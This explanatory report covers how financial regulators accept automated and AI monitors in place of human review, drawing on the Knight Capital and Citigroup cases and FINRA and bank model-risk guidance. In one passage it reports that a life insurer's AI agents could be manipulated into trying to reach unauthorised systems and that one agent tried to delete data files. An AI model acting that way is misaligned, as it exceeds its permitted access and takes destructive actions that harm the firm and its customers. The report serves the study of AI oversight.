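# Automated oversight in place of human review: what financial regulators and the EU AI Act accept

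## What human review is for, and how machines have entered it

Banks, brokers and insurers use automated systems to decide who receives credit, which card payments to block, what to charge for a policy and when to buy or sell a security. Human oversight means that people monitor such a system, judge its outputs and can intervene. Automated oversight gives some or all of that work to software, which may also be an AI model. A program that checks another system's outputs or actions is called an automated monitor. Firms want these monitors mainly because their staff could not review all the decisions the firms make. Financial supervisors, the public authorities that examine regulated firms, must therefore decide how much of the oversight software may take over, which depends a good deal on what the human reviewer was there to do.

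### The jobs of one reviewer

Suppose a bank employee reads a credit model's loan refusals before the bank sends them. The employee catches an error by noticing that the model took an applicant's income from the wrong line of a payslip. If the same mistake turns up in forty files that morning, the employee can stop the harm by holding back the letters and switching off the model. To do this, the employee needs the authority to act as well as the ability to spot the mistake, and must act before the letters go out.

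In another file, the model may have read every figure correctly and the refusal may still be a poor decision, because the applicant's income fell during six months of illness and has since recovered. To notice this, a reviewer has to weigh the applicant's individual circumstances. Some applicants will telephone afterwards and ask the bank to reconsider, which helps them only if whoever answers can change the outcome. The employee's name is also on the file, so that somebody has to account for the refusal when a court or a supervisor asks about it.

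Regulators describe the purpose of oversight in similar terms. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities internationally. The June 2026 consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes effective human oversight as oversight that improves decisions, prevents harm or provides redress.

Software can already catch errors and stop harm in some settings. In one FSB case study, a medium-sized regional bank built an AI assistant for the staff who approve loans to small businesses. In the bank's test cases, the assistant matched manual review at finding inconsistent data and possible signs of fraud. The FSB does not give the number of cases or their difficulty, so the result shows only that parity is possible on that bank's material. A program can also block a payment or halt a trading algorithm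 faster than any person could.

Individual circumstances are a harder matter. In *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, the lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło argues that only people can understand the broader context in which an AI system operates, so they should remain the final arbiters of its use. The claim about ability is open to doubt, because a language model can read a letter about an illness and take it into account. Wojdyło concedes that machines may exceed human capacities in some areas, and argues mainly from values, saying that European lawmakers chose to give humans primacy out of respect for human dignity and autonomy. If that is the reason for having a human reviewer, it still applies when a machine is more accurate.

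An appeal also needs a person who can hear something new, explain the result and change it. A program can accept a complaint and run the application again, but the same model with the same data will probably return the same refusal. A firm could reasonably screen appeals with a different model, which might return a different result, but the customer would still lack that person. Responsibility is the clearest case of something a machine cannot take over, because an automated monitor cannot pay a fine or lose a licence. In the draft, the FSB holds that financial institutions and individuals keep ultimate accountability even where machines do most of the active monitoring. A bank that removes the reviewer has to place that responsibility on someone else, who will often be further from the decision.

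A human reviewer can also fail to do any of this. The FSB calls oversight meaningful when the people who carry it out have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. An employee who does not understand the credit model lacks the ability, and one who needs a manager's signature to reverse a refusal lacks the authority. Reviewers whom the bank pays by the number of files they close lack the incentive, and will tend towards rubber-stamping, the routine approval of outputs without examining them. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, also makes rubber-stamping more likely. A fair comparison is therefore between the automated monitor and the reviewer a firm actually has.

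### Substitute and supplement

An automated monitor can be a supplement, which helps the person doing the check, or a substitute, which replaces the human check.

The small-business lender's assistant supplements human review. It extracts figures from an applicant's financial documents, drafts the written case for the credit and points out risks, and a human credit approver then decides. The bank cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. It also reported accuracy of over 80% in extracting financial data, and approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material. That accuracy allows for nearly one extraction in five to be wrong, which would be alarming in a system that worked alone but is tolerable in an assistant, provided that the approver checks the draft against the accounts.

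Consumer credit can illustrate how a machine substitutes for human review. The FSB reports that several banks have models that approve or decline requests for credit cards and car loans. A bank that automates these decisions can still have human oversight if it employs people to check them. But if it installs a second model that compares every decision with the bank's lending policy, releases those that comply and returns the others to the first model for rescoring, and no employee sees any of them, the second model is a substitute for human review, however accurate it may be.

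Wojdyło reads the European Union's AI Act as allowing machines to supply information to the person who oversees a system, but not to replace that person's own awareness of what the system is doing.

### Why firms want automated oversight

If a lender made 50,000 automated decisions a day and a reviewer needed five minutes to check each one, reviewing them all would take about 4,167 hours. The lender would need 521 people reviewing full time, eight hours a day, before allowing for absences. Paying them would use up most of the savings from automating the decisions.

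The lender could shorten the review to thirty seconds a file, which would reduce the work to about 417 hours, or 52 reviewers. But thirty seconds is hardly enough to open the applicant's documents, so reviewers would likely rubber-stamp the decisions. The lender could instead check a random 2% of files, or 1,000 a day, which would take ten or eleven people. They would learn a fair amount about how the model behaves in general but nothing about the other 49,000 applicants.

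Or the lender could install an automated monitor that examines every decision and flags the most doubtful 1% for human review. Five or six people can read 500 files a day properly. This option is attractive, but it blurs the distinction between supplement and substitute. The monitor supplements human review for the 500 flagged files, which a person still decides, but substitutes for it in the other 49,500, even if the lender's policy documents describe the whole arrangement as human oversight. The arrangement's safety depends largely on the wrong decisions that the monitor fails to flag, which no reviewer will see unless the lender also samples the unflagged files.

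Actual volumes can be far larger. The FSB describes an internationally active bank whose AI systems monitored more than 80 million signals a day across transactions, card and online payments and digital banking, too many for people to review one at a time. The bank has since added a system that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules for detecting them. Its fraud analysts must approve each new rule before it takes effect, so human review has moved from individual payments to the rules applied to many payments. The system has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the bank's fraud losses fell by over 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. The FSB says the system contributed to that fall but does not separate its effect from that of other measures.

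### The forms of oversight

Regulators have names for the different ways of dividing this work. The 2019 ethics guidelines from an expert group set up by the European Commission use the terms human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. The FSB uses all three and adds AI-in-the-loop. The examples in the table apply these terms to the imaginary lender.

| Arrangement | What people do | At the lender with 50,000 decisions a day |
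|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve each decision before it takes effect | 521 reviewers read every file |
| Human-on-the-loop | Intervene periodically or only when needed | Staff take over when the credit model reports low confidence |
| AI-in-the-loop | Stay in control, with AI that supports them, for example by raising alerts | Staff examine the 500 files that the monitor flags |
| Human-in-command | Set the limits and the degree of autonomy, without following individual decisions | A credit committee caps the size of automated loans and studies monthly refusal rates |

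The boundaries between these categories are less firm than they look in the table. In Principle's account of human-on-the-loop has a person monitoring the process as it runs, while the FSB's version allows the person to be absent until something calls for attention. The FSB gives the example of a customer service chatbot that alerts a human agent when software detects frustration in the customer's messages. There, a machine decides when the human should look, which comes close to AI-in-the-loop. Many people in the industry struggle to explain how a "human in the loop" should work in practice, according to *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, a post on the AI policy blog of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

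Firms can combine the arrangements, and often need to. A lender that relies on human-in-command has people who can answer for the system as a whole, but nobody who has read the applicant's file. It can fill part of that gap with what the FSB calls contestability, which lets customers appeal decisions such as a loan refusal they suspect of bias. The FSB also lists the kill switch, which lets people halt or constrain a system. Neither mechanism requires anyone to review decisions routinely.

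### AI agents

All of these arrangements are easier to run when the automated system produces one output at a time. A credit model scores an application, and a reviewer can accept or reject the score. An AI agent, by contrast, plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with limited human direction. An agent told to process the same application might request missing documents, query a credit bureau, compare bank statements, write to the applicant and prepare the payment, so it is no longer obvious what the reviewer should approve.

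The FSB warns that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong in any of them, and that real-time human monitoring becomes impractical as firms use more agents. If the imaginary lender's agents took 200 steps for each application, they would take ten million steps a day. Spending only five seconds reviewing each step would take nearly 14,000 hours, more than three times as long as reviewing the finished decisions. Reviewing only the finished file takes less time, but it may not reveal that the agent opened other customers' records along the way. The FSB accepts that effective monitoring may in some cases require another AI agent or some other form of AI.

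The OECD blog post, which draws on a British programme that examines AI systems in live markets, says agents have too many possible execution paths for a firm to test them all before release. Firms often fall back on human control, which the post calls a limited way to verify everything an agent might do. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and that one agent tried to delete data files.

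A firm can require human approval at chosen points rather than at every step. The FSB's final guidance of October 2026 recommends clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, as Reuters reported in The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A lender might require approval for any payment above a set amount, or for any attempt to use a database outside the agent's task. This lets people focus on the steps that matter most, but their approval then depends on automated checks to recognise those steps and stop the agent in time.

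### Law, guidance and recommendations

The rules on who or what may do the checking differ in legal force. Binding law creates duties that authorities and courts can enforce. For example, if an AI system breaches the EU's AI Act and presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, a national authority can order its withdrawal from the market.

Supervisory guidance usually explains how an authority interprets existing rules. Financial regulation in OECD countries is broadly technology-neutral, meaning the same requirements apply whatever technology a firm uses. Guidance can clarify, for example, how a long-standing duty to validate models applies to a language model. A firm that departs from guidance does not necessarily break the law, but it should expect its supervisor to ask how else it meets the underlying requirement.

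The FSB is an international body whose decisions create no legal rights or obligations, and its 12 sound practices for AI are voluntary. The law firm Skadden still expects them to influence supervisory practice (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). But the FSB states that following them does not release a firm from local legal requirements, so a bank cannot cite the FSB's acceptance of AI-in-the-loop as a defence where its country's law requires a person to make the check.

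## Algorithmic trading: checks that the law requires to be automatic

Some securities trading laws require automatic checks on orders. Trading firms use programs that decide when to buy or sell, at what price and in what quantity, and these programs can send thousands of orders before anyone has read the first. Regulators in the United States and the European Union therefore require firms to have software that stops bad orders before they reach the market, and having an employee watch the orders on a screen does not satisfy this requirement.

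### The US market access rule and Knight Capital

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that let customers use their access. Subsection (c)(1) requires a firm's controls to be reasonably designed to systematically prevent two kinds of order. The first is an order that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold. The second is an erroneous order, meaning one that falls outside set price or size limits or appears to be a duplicate. Subsection (e) adds duties for people. The firm must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply.

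The first firm the SEC penalised under the rule was Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Knight's order router, which split customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order, but Knight moved that counter to another part of the code in 2005 and did not retest the function.

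In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on the router, but a technician missed one of its eight servers and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function. On the morning of 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the missed server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without counting how many shares it had already traded. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others, and lost over $460 million on them.

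Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades. It did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Most importantly, Knight had not connected the tool to the router, so the orders continued after the account had passed its limit. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times that limit. Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those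 as well.

Knight had some automatic checks, but most examined orders before they reached the router. A price cap inside the router did not apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. According to the order, Knight violated the rule partly by relying on a tool that depended entirely on people, when it needed an automated control to stop orders at a firm-wide threshold. The SEC also criticised the lack of human checks elsewhere. It found that a second review of the software installation could have prevented the incident, and that technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. On this reading of the rule,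 human checks are most useful before trading starts, but software must be able to stop orders once trading is under way.

### The EU standard

The EU's equivalent, known in the industry as RTS 6, divides the work between people and machines in more detail. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. The table sets out its main duties, following the articles of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016).

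| Duty | Article | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits on price, order value, order volume and number of messages | 15(1) | Blocks or cancels an order outside the limits | Set the limits, and release a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances |
| Limit on repeated execution | 15(3) | Disables the trading system after a set number of repeats | A designated employee switches it back on |
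| Kill functionality | 12 | Cancels any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Use it as an emergency measure |
| Surveillance for market manipulation | 13 | Examines all orders and raises alerts by the next trading day | Investigate, and report suspicious cases |
| Real-time monitoring | 16 | Raises an alert within five seconds of the event | Watch for disorderly trading and take remedial action |
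| Yearly self-assessment | 9 | – | The risk function writes a report, internal audit examines it and senior management approves it |

Only the pre-trade limits and the limit on repeated execution have to work without anyone deciding to act. The firm must be able to use the kill functionality, and Article 2 requires compliance staff either to have direct access to it or to be in contact at all times with someone who does. Surveillance for manipulation has to be automated, but the software only flags suspected manipulation. Employees cross-check what it flags against the firm's other trading, and the compliance function decides whether to report a case to the authorities. The firm must also review each year whether the system keeps false alarms and missed cases low.

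The published version of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires real-time monitoring by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that does not report to that trader. The text that the Commission adopted in 2016 could be read as allowing either one to monitor alone. The five-second limit on alerts applies only to the software. Staff must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must act as soon as possible after an alert, but neither duty has a limit in seconds or minutes. A firm can therefore receive alerts on time and still lose a good deal of money while its staff work out what they mean.

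The yearly self-assessment includes a stress test under Article 10. The firm must run its systems and controls at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Such a test would likely have caught the problem with Knight's monitoring tool, which fell behind on a busy morning.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket

The United Kingdom kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and its regulators have published the most detailed account of such controls in use. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in London, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the American bank's London trading firm, meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, describes how the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units and left the dollar-value field empty. Each unit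 was worth over $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

One figure on the screen should have exposed the mistake. The system calculated it by multiplying the number of units by a price, but the price feed was not working, so the system used minus one as the price. The screen therefore showed minus 58 million, the figure the trader expected for a sale of that size, and the trader went ahead.

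At 08:56 a window opened with a list of 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms, counts 65 of them as hard blocks, which an individual trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, which a trader can override. One soft block was triggered because it applied to baskets worth more than $100 million in total. It lacked market data, so it displayed a message that it could not show the basket's value. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click, without scrolling down, and then clicked "OK" in a final confirmation window that showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion.

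The FCA's figures show how far the orders went:

| What happened | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stopped orders in the entry system | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejected orders because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended orders during execution | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders stayed open until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6bn |

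Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the cancellation. The automatic controls did much to keep the figure that low, but luck also helped, because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads its sales over the day. A faster one could have sold far more in the same 14 minutes.

The people monitoring trades contributed very little. At 08:48, eight minutes before the order, the desk that normally watched in-house trades had handed over to colleagues who usually watched clients' orders, because of staff leave. In six seconds the system sent these colleagues 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million, and they escalated none of them. When share prices fell, they telephoned trading desks and read the newswires to find out why. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a separate risk team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That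 team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, some 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the error alone at 09:07, when a risk screen showed a fast-growing short position of $800 million instead of the expected long position of about $1.1 billion. The cancellation went through at 09:10:30, after several attempts. By then an index of European shares outside the UK had dropped by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total, each after a 30% discount for settling.

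### Blocks and warnings

Both regulators regarded the lack of a hard block as the main failure. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013 to cancel any basket above a set total value, which was $4 billion in 2022. The London desk had only a soft block. The FCA concluded that the New York control would have prevented the incident, which is hard to dispute because the basket was 111 times the New York limit.

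A hard block and a soft block can run the same test, but they differ in who decides what happens after an order fails it. A soft block leaves the decision to the trader who has just made the mistake and who, in this case, had seen a figure that appeared to confirm the order was right. A long list of warnings makes this worse because the trader has no quick way to tell the serious ones from the routine ones.

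Hard blocks also depend on people to set their thresholds. Citigroup's hard block on single orders allowed anything up to $2 billion, and the firm cut that to $250 million three days after the incident. Another control suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far. Staff had raised the trigger from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the incident.

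RTS 6 allows exceptions to a hard block because a very large order is sometimes genuine. Under Article 15(6), a firm may submit a blocked order for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances if the risk management function verifies the order and a designated individual authorises it.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has since made the distinction more explicit. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, it examined firms' pre-trade controls together with national authorities and found that practices often differed and were not always robust. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended. A control that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, and traders should not be able to get round a hard block by splitting an order. ESMA recommends that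 overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. Several soft blocks in a row should also trigger an alert to monitoring staff.

The briefing also covers failures like Knight's. According to the briefing, firms should apply limits to both the original order and each smaller order made from it. They should also check the running total so that a looping algorithm cannot trade more than the customer asked for. Knight's router had no such check when it failed.

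### AI in trading controls

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, so ESMA's briefing applies their existing duties to it. The briefing says supervisors should look at how firms take account of AI in the yearly self-assessment. Compliance staff must already have a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to say how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations of a model can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

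Some firms use AI, including generative models, to produce signals about what to trade, which conventional software then turns into orders, often without human intervention. ESMA says firms should consider the risks of such signals when they design their pre-trade controls. A fixed limit suits this arrangement well because it works the same way whether the order came from a person, a simple formula or a neural network.

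Some firms require a trader to authorise orders before they go to market. ESMA still counts this as algorithmic trading if an algorithm has determined any parameter of the order, such as its price, timing or quantity, so these firms still need the automatic controls.

The briefing is not binding, and firms do not have to explain why they depart from it. National authorities have started to circulate it, and the Central Bank of Ireland did so in April with *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing's passages on AI are about models that trade. ESMA repeats that the trader and an independent risk function must both carry out monitoring, and adds that the risk function needs the powers and tools to challenge the trader. That would make it difficult for a firm to replace either one with an AI monitor, although the firm could certainly use one to give both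 better alerts.

In the UK, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which has no specific guidance on AI, examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. But at some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders, and at some, a few employees had to deal with a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse. The sample is small, and the review relied partly on the firms' self-assessments. Still, as in the Citigroup case, the blocks worked better than the people who had to respond to alerts.

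### How far the precedent reaches

In trading, regulators accept a machine as the last check before an action takes effect, and will punish a firm that has only a person there. But they made only a particular kind of check automatic, so this does not by itself show that they should accept the same for loans or AI agents.

A price or size limit is a fixed rule. An order for $3 billion exceeds a limit of $2 billion, and no further information about the order would change that. When such a check fails, it is usually because the limit was missing or too high, the data did not arrive, or nobody had connected the check to the system it was supposed to stop. People can find and correct these faults, all of which occurred at Knight or Citigroup. An AI model that judges whether a loan refusal is reasonable can have complete data and a working connection and still be wrong, because the answer depends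 on how much weight an applicant's illness or new job deserves. The firm could make the model's verdict a hard block, but that would not make the judgement more accurate.

RTS 6 itself reflects this difference. Software decides whether an order is too large. When a pattern of orders might amount to market manipulation, which depends partly on what the trader was trying to do, the software raises an alert and people investigate. A loan decision is more like the manipulation case.

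A wrong refusal can also do more harm in lending than in trading. If a limit stops a genuine order, the firm can have it verified and send it later, perhaps at a worse price. A wrongly refused borrower may lose a house purchase and may never learn that a second program confirmed the first one's mistake. Speed is also a weaker reason for automatic checks in lending. Nobody could have read Knight's orders as they left the router, but a refusal letter can wait a few hours for a person to review it. The imaginary lender lacked reviewers because of their cost, not because they were too slow.

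AI agents fall between the two. Some of the triggers for human approval described earlier, such as a cap on payments, are fixed rules. A firm could also limit how often an agent may repeat a step before it must stop and wait for an employee. These controls closely resemble those in Article 15, and the lessons from trading apply to them too. A payment limit should apply to the running total as well as to each payment, or an agent could exceed a cap of €10,000 by making eleven payments of €9,000. It should also stop the agent without relying on someone to read an alert. Such limits would not catch an agent that sent a customer the wrong advice while staying within all of them.

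## United States: supervision of brokers and of bank models

American brokerages must supervise their staff, including by checking what staff write to customers, to find misconduct that a limit on order size would not catch, such as promising a customer a guaranteed return. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body that submits its rules to the SEC, makes people responsible for these checks but allows software to do most of the reading. Bank regulators also expect people to examine the models that banks use, but their April 2026 guidance on how to do this excludes generative AI and AI agents.

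### The duties in FINRA Rule 3110

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires each brokerage to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA rules. The firm must assign every registered employee to someone responsible for supervising that employee's activities. It must also designate registered principals, managers who hold a FINRA registration for this role, for each type of business it conducts. The firm keeps final responsibility for supervision.

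The firm's procedures must require a registered principal to review all its securities transactions and record the review in writing. They must also require a registered principal to review e-mails and other written messages. In correspondence with customers, the firm has to identify complaints, instructions, and matters concerning funds and securities. In both correspondence and internal messages, it has to identify subjects that other rules single out for review, such as exchanges between research analysts and other departments about the contents of a research report.

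The supplementary material, a set of numbered paragraphs at the end of the rule, keeps the review manageable for principals, who would have far too much to read if the rule were taken literally. Paragraph .05 lets a firm concentrate on the riskiest transactions, so principals need not examine every transaction in detail. Paragraph .06 lets the firm decide, based on risk, how much correspondence to review beyond that on the listed subjects. If staff may send messages before anyone has reviewed them, the firm must train them in its procedures, document the training and check that they comply. Under paragraph .08, a principal may delegate parts of the review to unregistered people but remains responsible for the result.

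### How software selects the messages

A brokerage's staff might send and receive 100,000 messages a day. The firm archives a copy of each, and screening software checks the text against a lexicon, a list of words and phrases such as "guaranteed" or "keep this between us", and flags perhaps 1% of the messages. A principal or delegate reads those 1,000 messages and either closes each case or passes it on for investigation. Under paragraph .07, merely opening a message does not count as reviewing it, and the firm must record who reviewed which message, on what date, and what the firm did about any significant regulatory issue.

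Nobody reads the other 99,000 messages, but they can still count as reviewed. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* (2014), which introduced the current rule, a firm can meet the evidence requirement if the software electronically records that it has reviewed them. The software replaces human review of these messages, although the rule names a principal as the reviewer. FINRA reconciles the two by treating the use of such software as "a direct exercise of supervision" by the principal.

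FINRA holds principals responsible for any flaw in the selection criteria that makes the system less than reasonably designed. Firms must understand the limitations of their software and consider what further review those limitations call for. Where software selects transactions, a principal must also review its parameters and document the review. Missing one message does not necessarily break the rule, because FINRA accepts that no supervisory system can guarantee compliance. A firm would find it much harder to defend a lexicon with no terms for guaranteed returns.

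The standard of evidence is lower for software than for people. A message counts as reviewed if a program scans it for 500 terms and logs the scan, but not if an employee only opens and closes it. A lexicon that lists only "guaranteed" and "risk-free" would miss a broker who writes "I've never seen one of these lose money", and the log would still show a completed review. The quality of the review depends on the program's criteria. A companion rule, 3120, requires designated principals to test the firm's supervisory procedures, including these criteria, and report the results to senior management at least once a year.

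Supervision can fail because of either the software or the people using it. In a related area, surveillance for market manipulation, FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes firms that set alert thresholds too low or too high to identify meaningful activity, or did not reassess them when their business changed. Other firms reviewed alerts late, gave the work too few resources or too little training, or did not document what they found. FINRA gives no numbers, so the report does not show which kind of failure is more common.

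### Language models and agents as reviewers

A language model might well catch the broker's remark about never losing money, because it does not depend on a list of exact words. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) gives the review of electronic correspondence as an example of how a firm might use generative AI in its supervisory system. A firm that does so should have procedures covering the model's reliability and accuracy, data privacy and model risk management, even if the AI is a feature of a product bought from another company. FINRA says the notice creates no new requirements or interpretations, so its 2014 position on messages that software passes presumably also applies when the software is a language model.

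A principal will find it harder to answer for a language model's criteria than for a lexicon. Anyone can read a list of 500 terms and notice that one is missing. The principal can read the firm's written instructions to a language model, but the model's behaviour also depends on billions of numerical weights that the principal cannot usefully inspect. The principal therefore has to rely on test results, which may no longer hold after the vendor updates the model. In its 2026 report, FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people check the outputs regularly for errors and bias.

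These are only suggestions, and FINRA has softened its wording slightly. In 2024 it wrote that procedures "should address" the reliability and accuracy of AI used in supervision, but in the 2026 report it wrote that procedures "may consider" reliability and accuracy.

AI agents could go further and take over the review of the 1,000 flagged messages. In the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, the executive who co-leads FINRA's work on generative AI, writes that firms are beginning to explore several types of agent, including surveillance agents. Surveillance agents monitor alerts or trading activity autonomously, with varying levels of human oversight. Ruppert cautions that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may be less transparent and predictable than traditional supervision assumes.

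Suppose an AI agent reads 1,000 messages flagged by a lexicon, closes 900 and sends 100 to a principal. FINRA's 2014 concession covers messages that software does not select for further review, but the lexicon selected these 900. The rule lets a principal delegate to unregistered "persons", a word that does not naturally include an AI agent. The firm could reply that the lexicon and the agent form a single surveillance system, which selected only 100 messages. Neither the 2014 notice nor the 2024 notice settles whether this is acceptable, so a cautious firm would still have a person read all 1,000.

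The 2026 report leaves the design of such oversight largely to firms. FINRA asks them to consider where to have a human in the loop, how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, and how to track and restrict its actions. It also warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make an agent's results hard to trace. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that agents remain a concern in the following year's edition, which calls for tighter controls on AI.

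### The case for relaxing human approval

FINRA is reviewing its supervision rules, but its October 2026 policy agenda lists no proposal to change how firms review messages under Rule 3110. The two supervision proposals closest to being filed cover branch offices and remote inspections. Broader changes will come in 2027 at the earliest. FINRA is also drafting guidance on AI tools, following a roundtable in September.

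The most important proposal here would change Rule 2210, on communications with the public. At present a registered principal must approve most retail communications before the firm uses them. A retail communication is a written message to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days, so a person must review advertisements and much else in advance. This requirement does not apply to posts in interactive online forums, or to messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. The 25-customer limit is awkward for a chatbot, because an answer given to 25 customers is correspondence, but giving it to a 26th could make it a retail communication that needed a principal's prior approval.

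FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes letting each firm decide which categories of retail communication need approval before use. The firm would have to weigh factors including the product's complexity, the preparer's experience, any performance figures and any past problems. If it dropped prior approval, it would have to train staff and follow up on compliance. FINRA plans to file the proposal with the SEC in the second quarter of 2027, so the existing approval requirement still applies.

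Industry commenters told FINRA that mandatory approval by a principal does not fit with extensive use of AI to supervise, review or approve communications. FINRA accepts that the speed and volume of AI-generated messages make the requirement hard to apply. It also expects that firms could use their staff better by reserving the most rigorous review for the riskiest material. FINRA is exploring AI to make its own reviews of firms' communications more efficient.

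Figures in the same notice suggest that a principal's approval is an imperfect check. Before using fund communications that contain performance rankings or comparisons published by the fund or a party connected to it, firms must get a principal's approval and then file them with FINRA. From 2023 to 2025 FINRA received 1,315 of these communications and found 176 of them (about 13%) non-compliant, even though a qualified principal had approved them. The category is narrow, and FINRA does not say how serious the faults were. FINRA called the rate relatively low and proposes to let firms file these communications up to ten business days after first use.

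FINRA says generative AI tools can be part of a reasonably designed system for reviewing communications if the firm vets, tests and monitors them, particularly for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). The firm would remain fully responsible for its communications, and its procedures would still have to provide for review by a qualified principal. In designing those procedures, the firm may consider the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate the AI tool, so human expertise would matter more for checking the tool than for checking each message.

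Some supporters of the change want firmer guidance. Arroyave, in *Comment on Regulatory Notice 26-14*, strongly supports risk-based supervision but objects that FINRA gives too little guidance on governing the technology that carries it out. Arroyave adds that supervision starts with capturing messages, so even a perfect monitor would miss those a broker sends through an app that the firm does not archive.

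### Banks and effective challenge

Bank regulators approach automated systems through model risk, the possibility of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. From 2011 their main guidance was SR 11-7, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve reference. Its guiding principle was effective challenge, which meant that objective, informed people should analyse a model critically and be able to get it changed. Under SR 11-7, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence, which are close to the qualities the FSB now looks for in meaningful oversight.

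Suppose the imaginary lender's developers built its credit model on data from years of low unemployment. A validator tests the model on data from a recession, finds that it underestimates defaults, and asks for a lower cap on automated loans. If the head of lending can ignore the request, the challenge is not effective, even if the analysis is good.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and assigns it to individuals with expertise, independence and enough standing to get changes made. But the agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to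 a breach of law or unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

The agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on banks' anti-money-laundering models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Many anti-money-laundering systems are automated monitors, and the general guidance now has to cover those that qualify as models.

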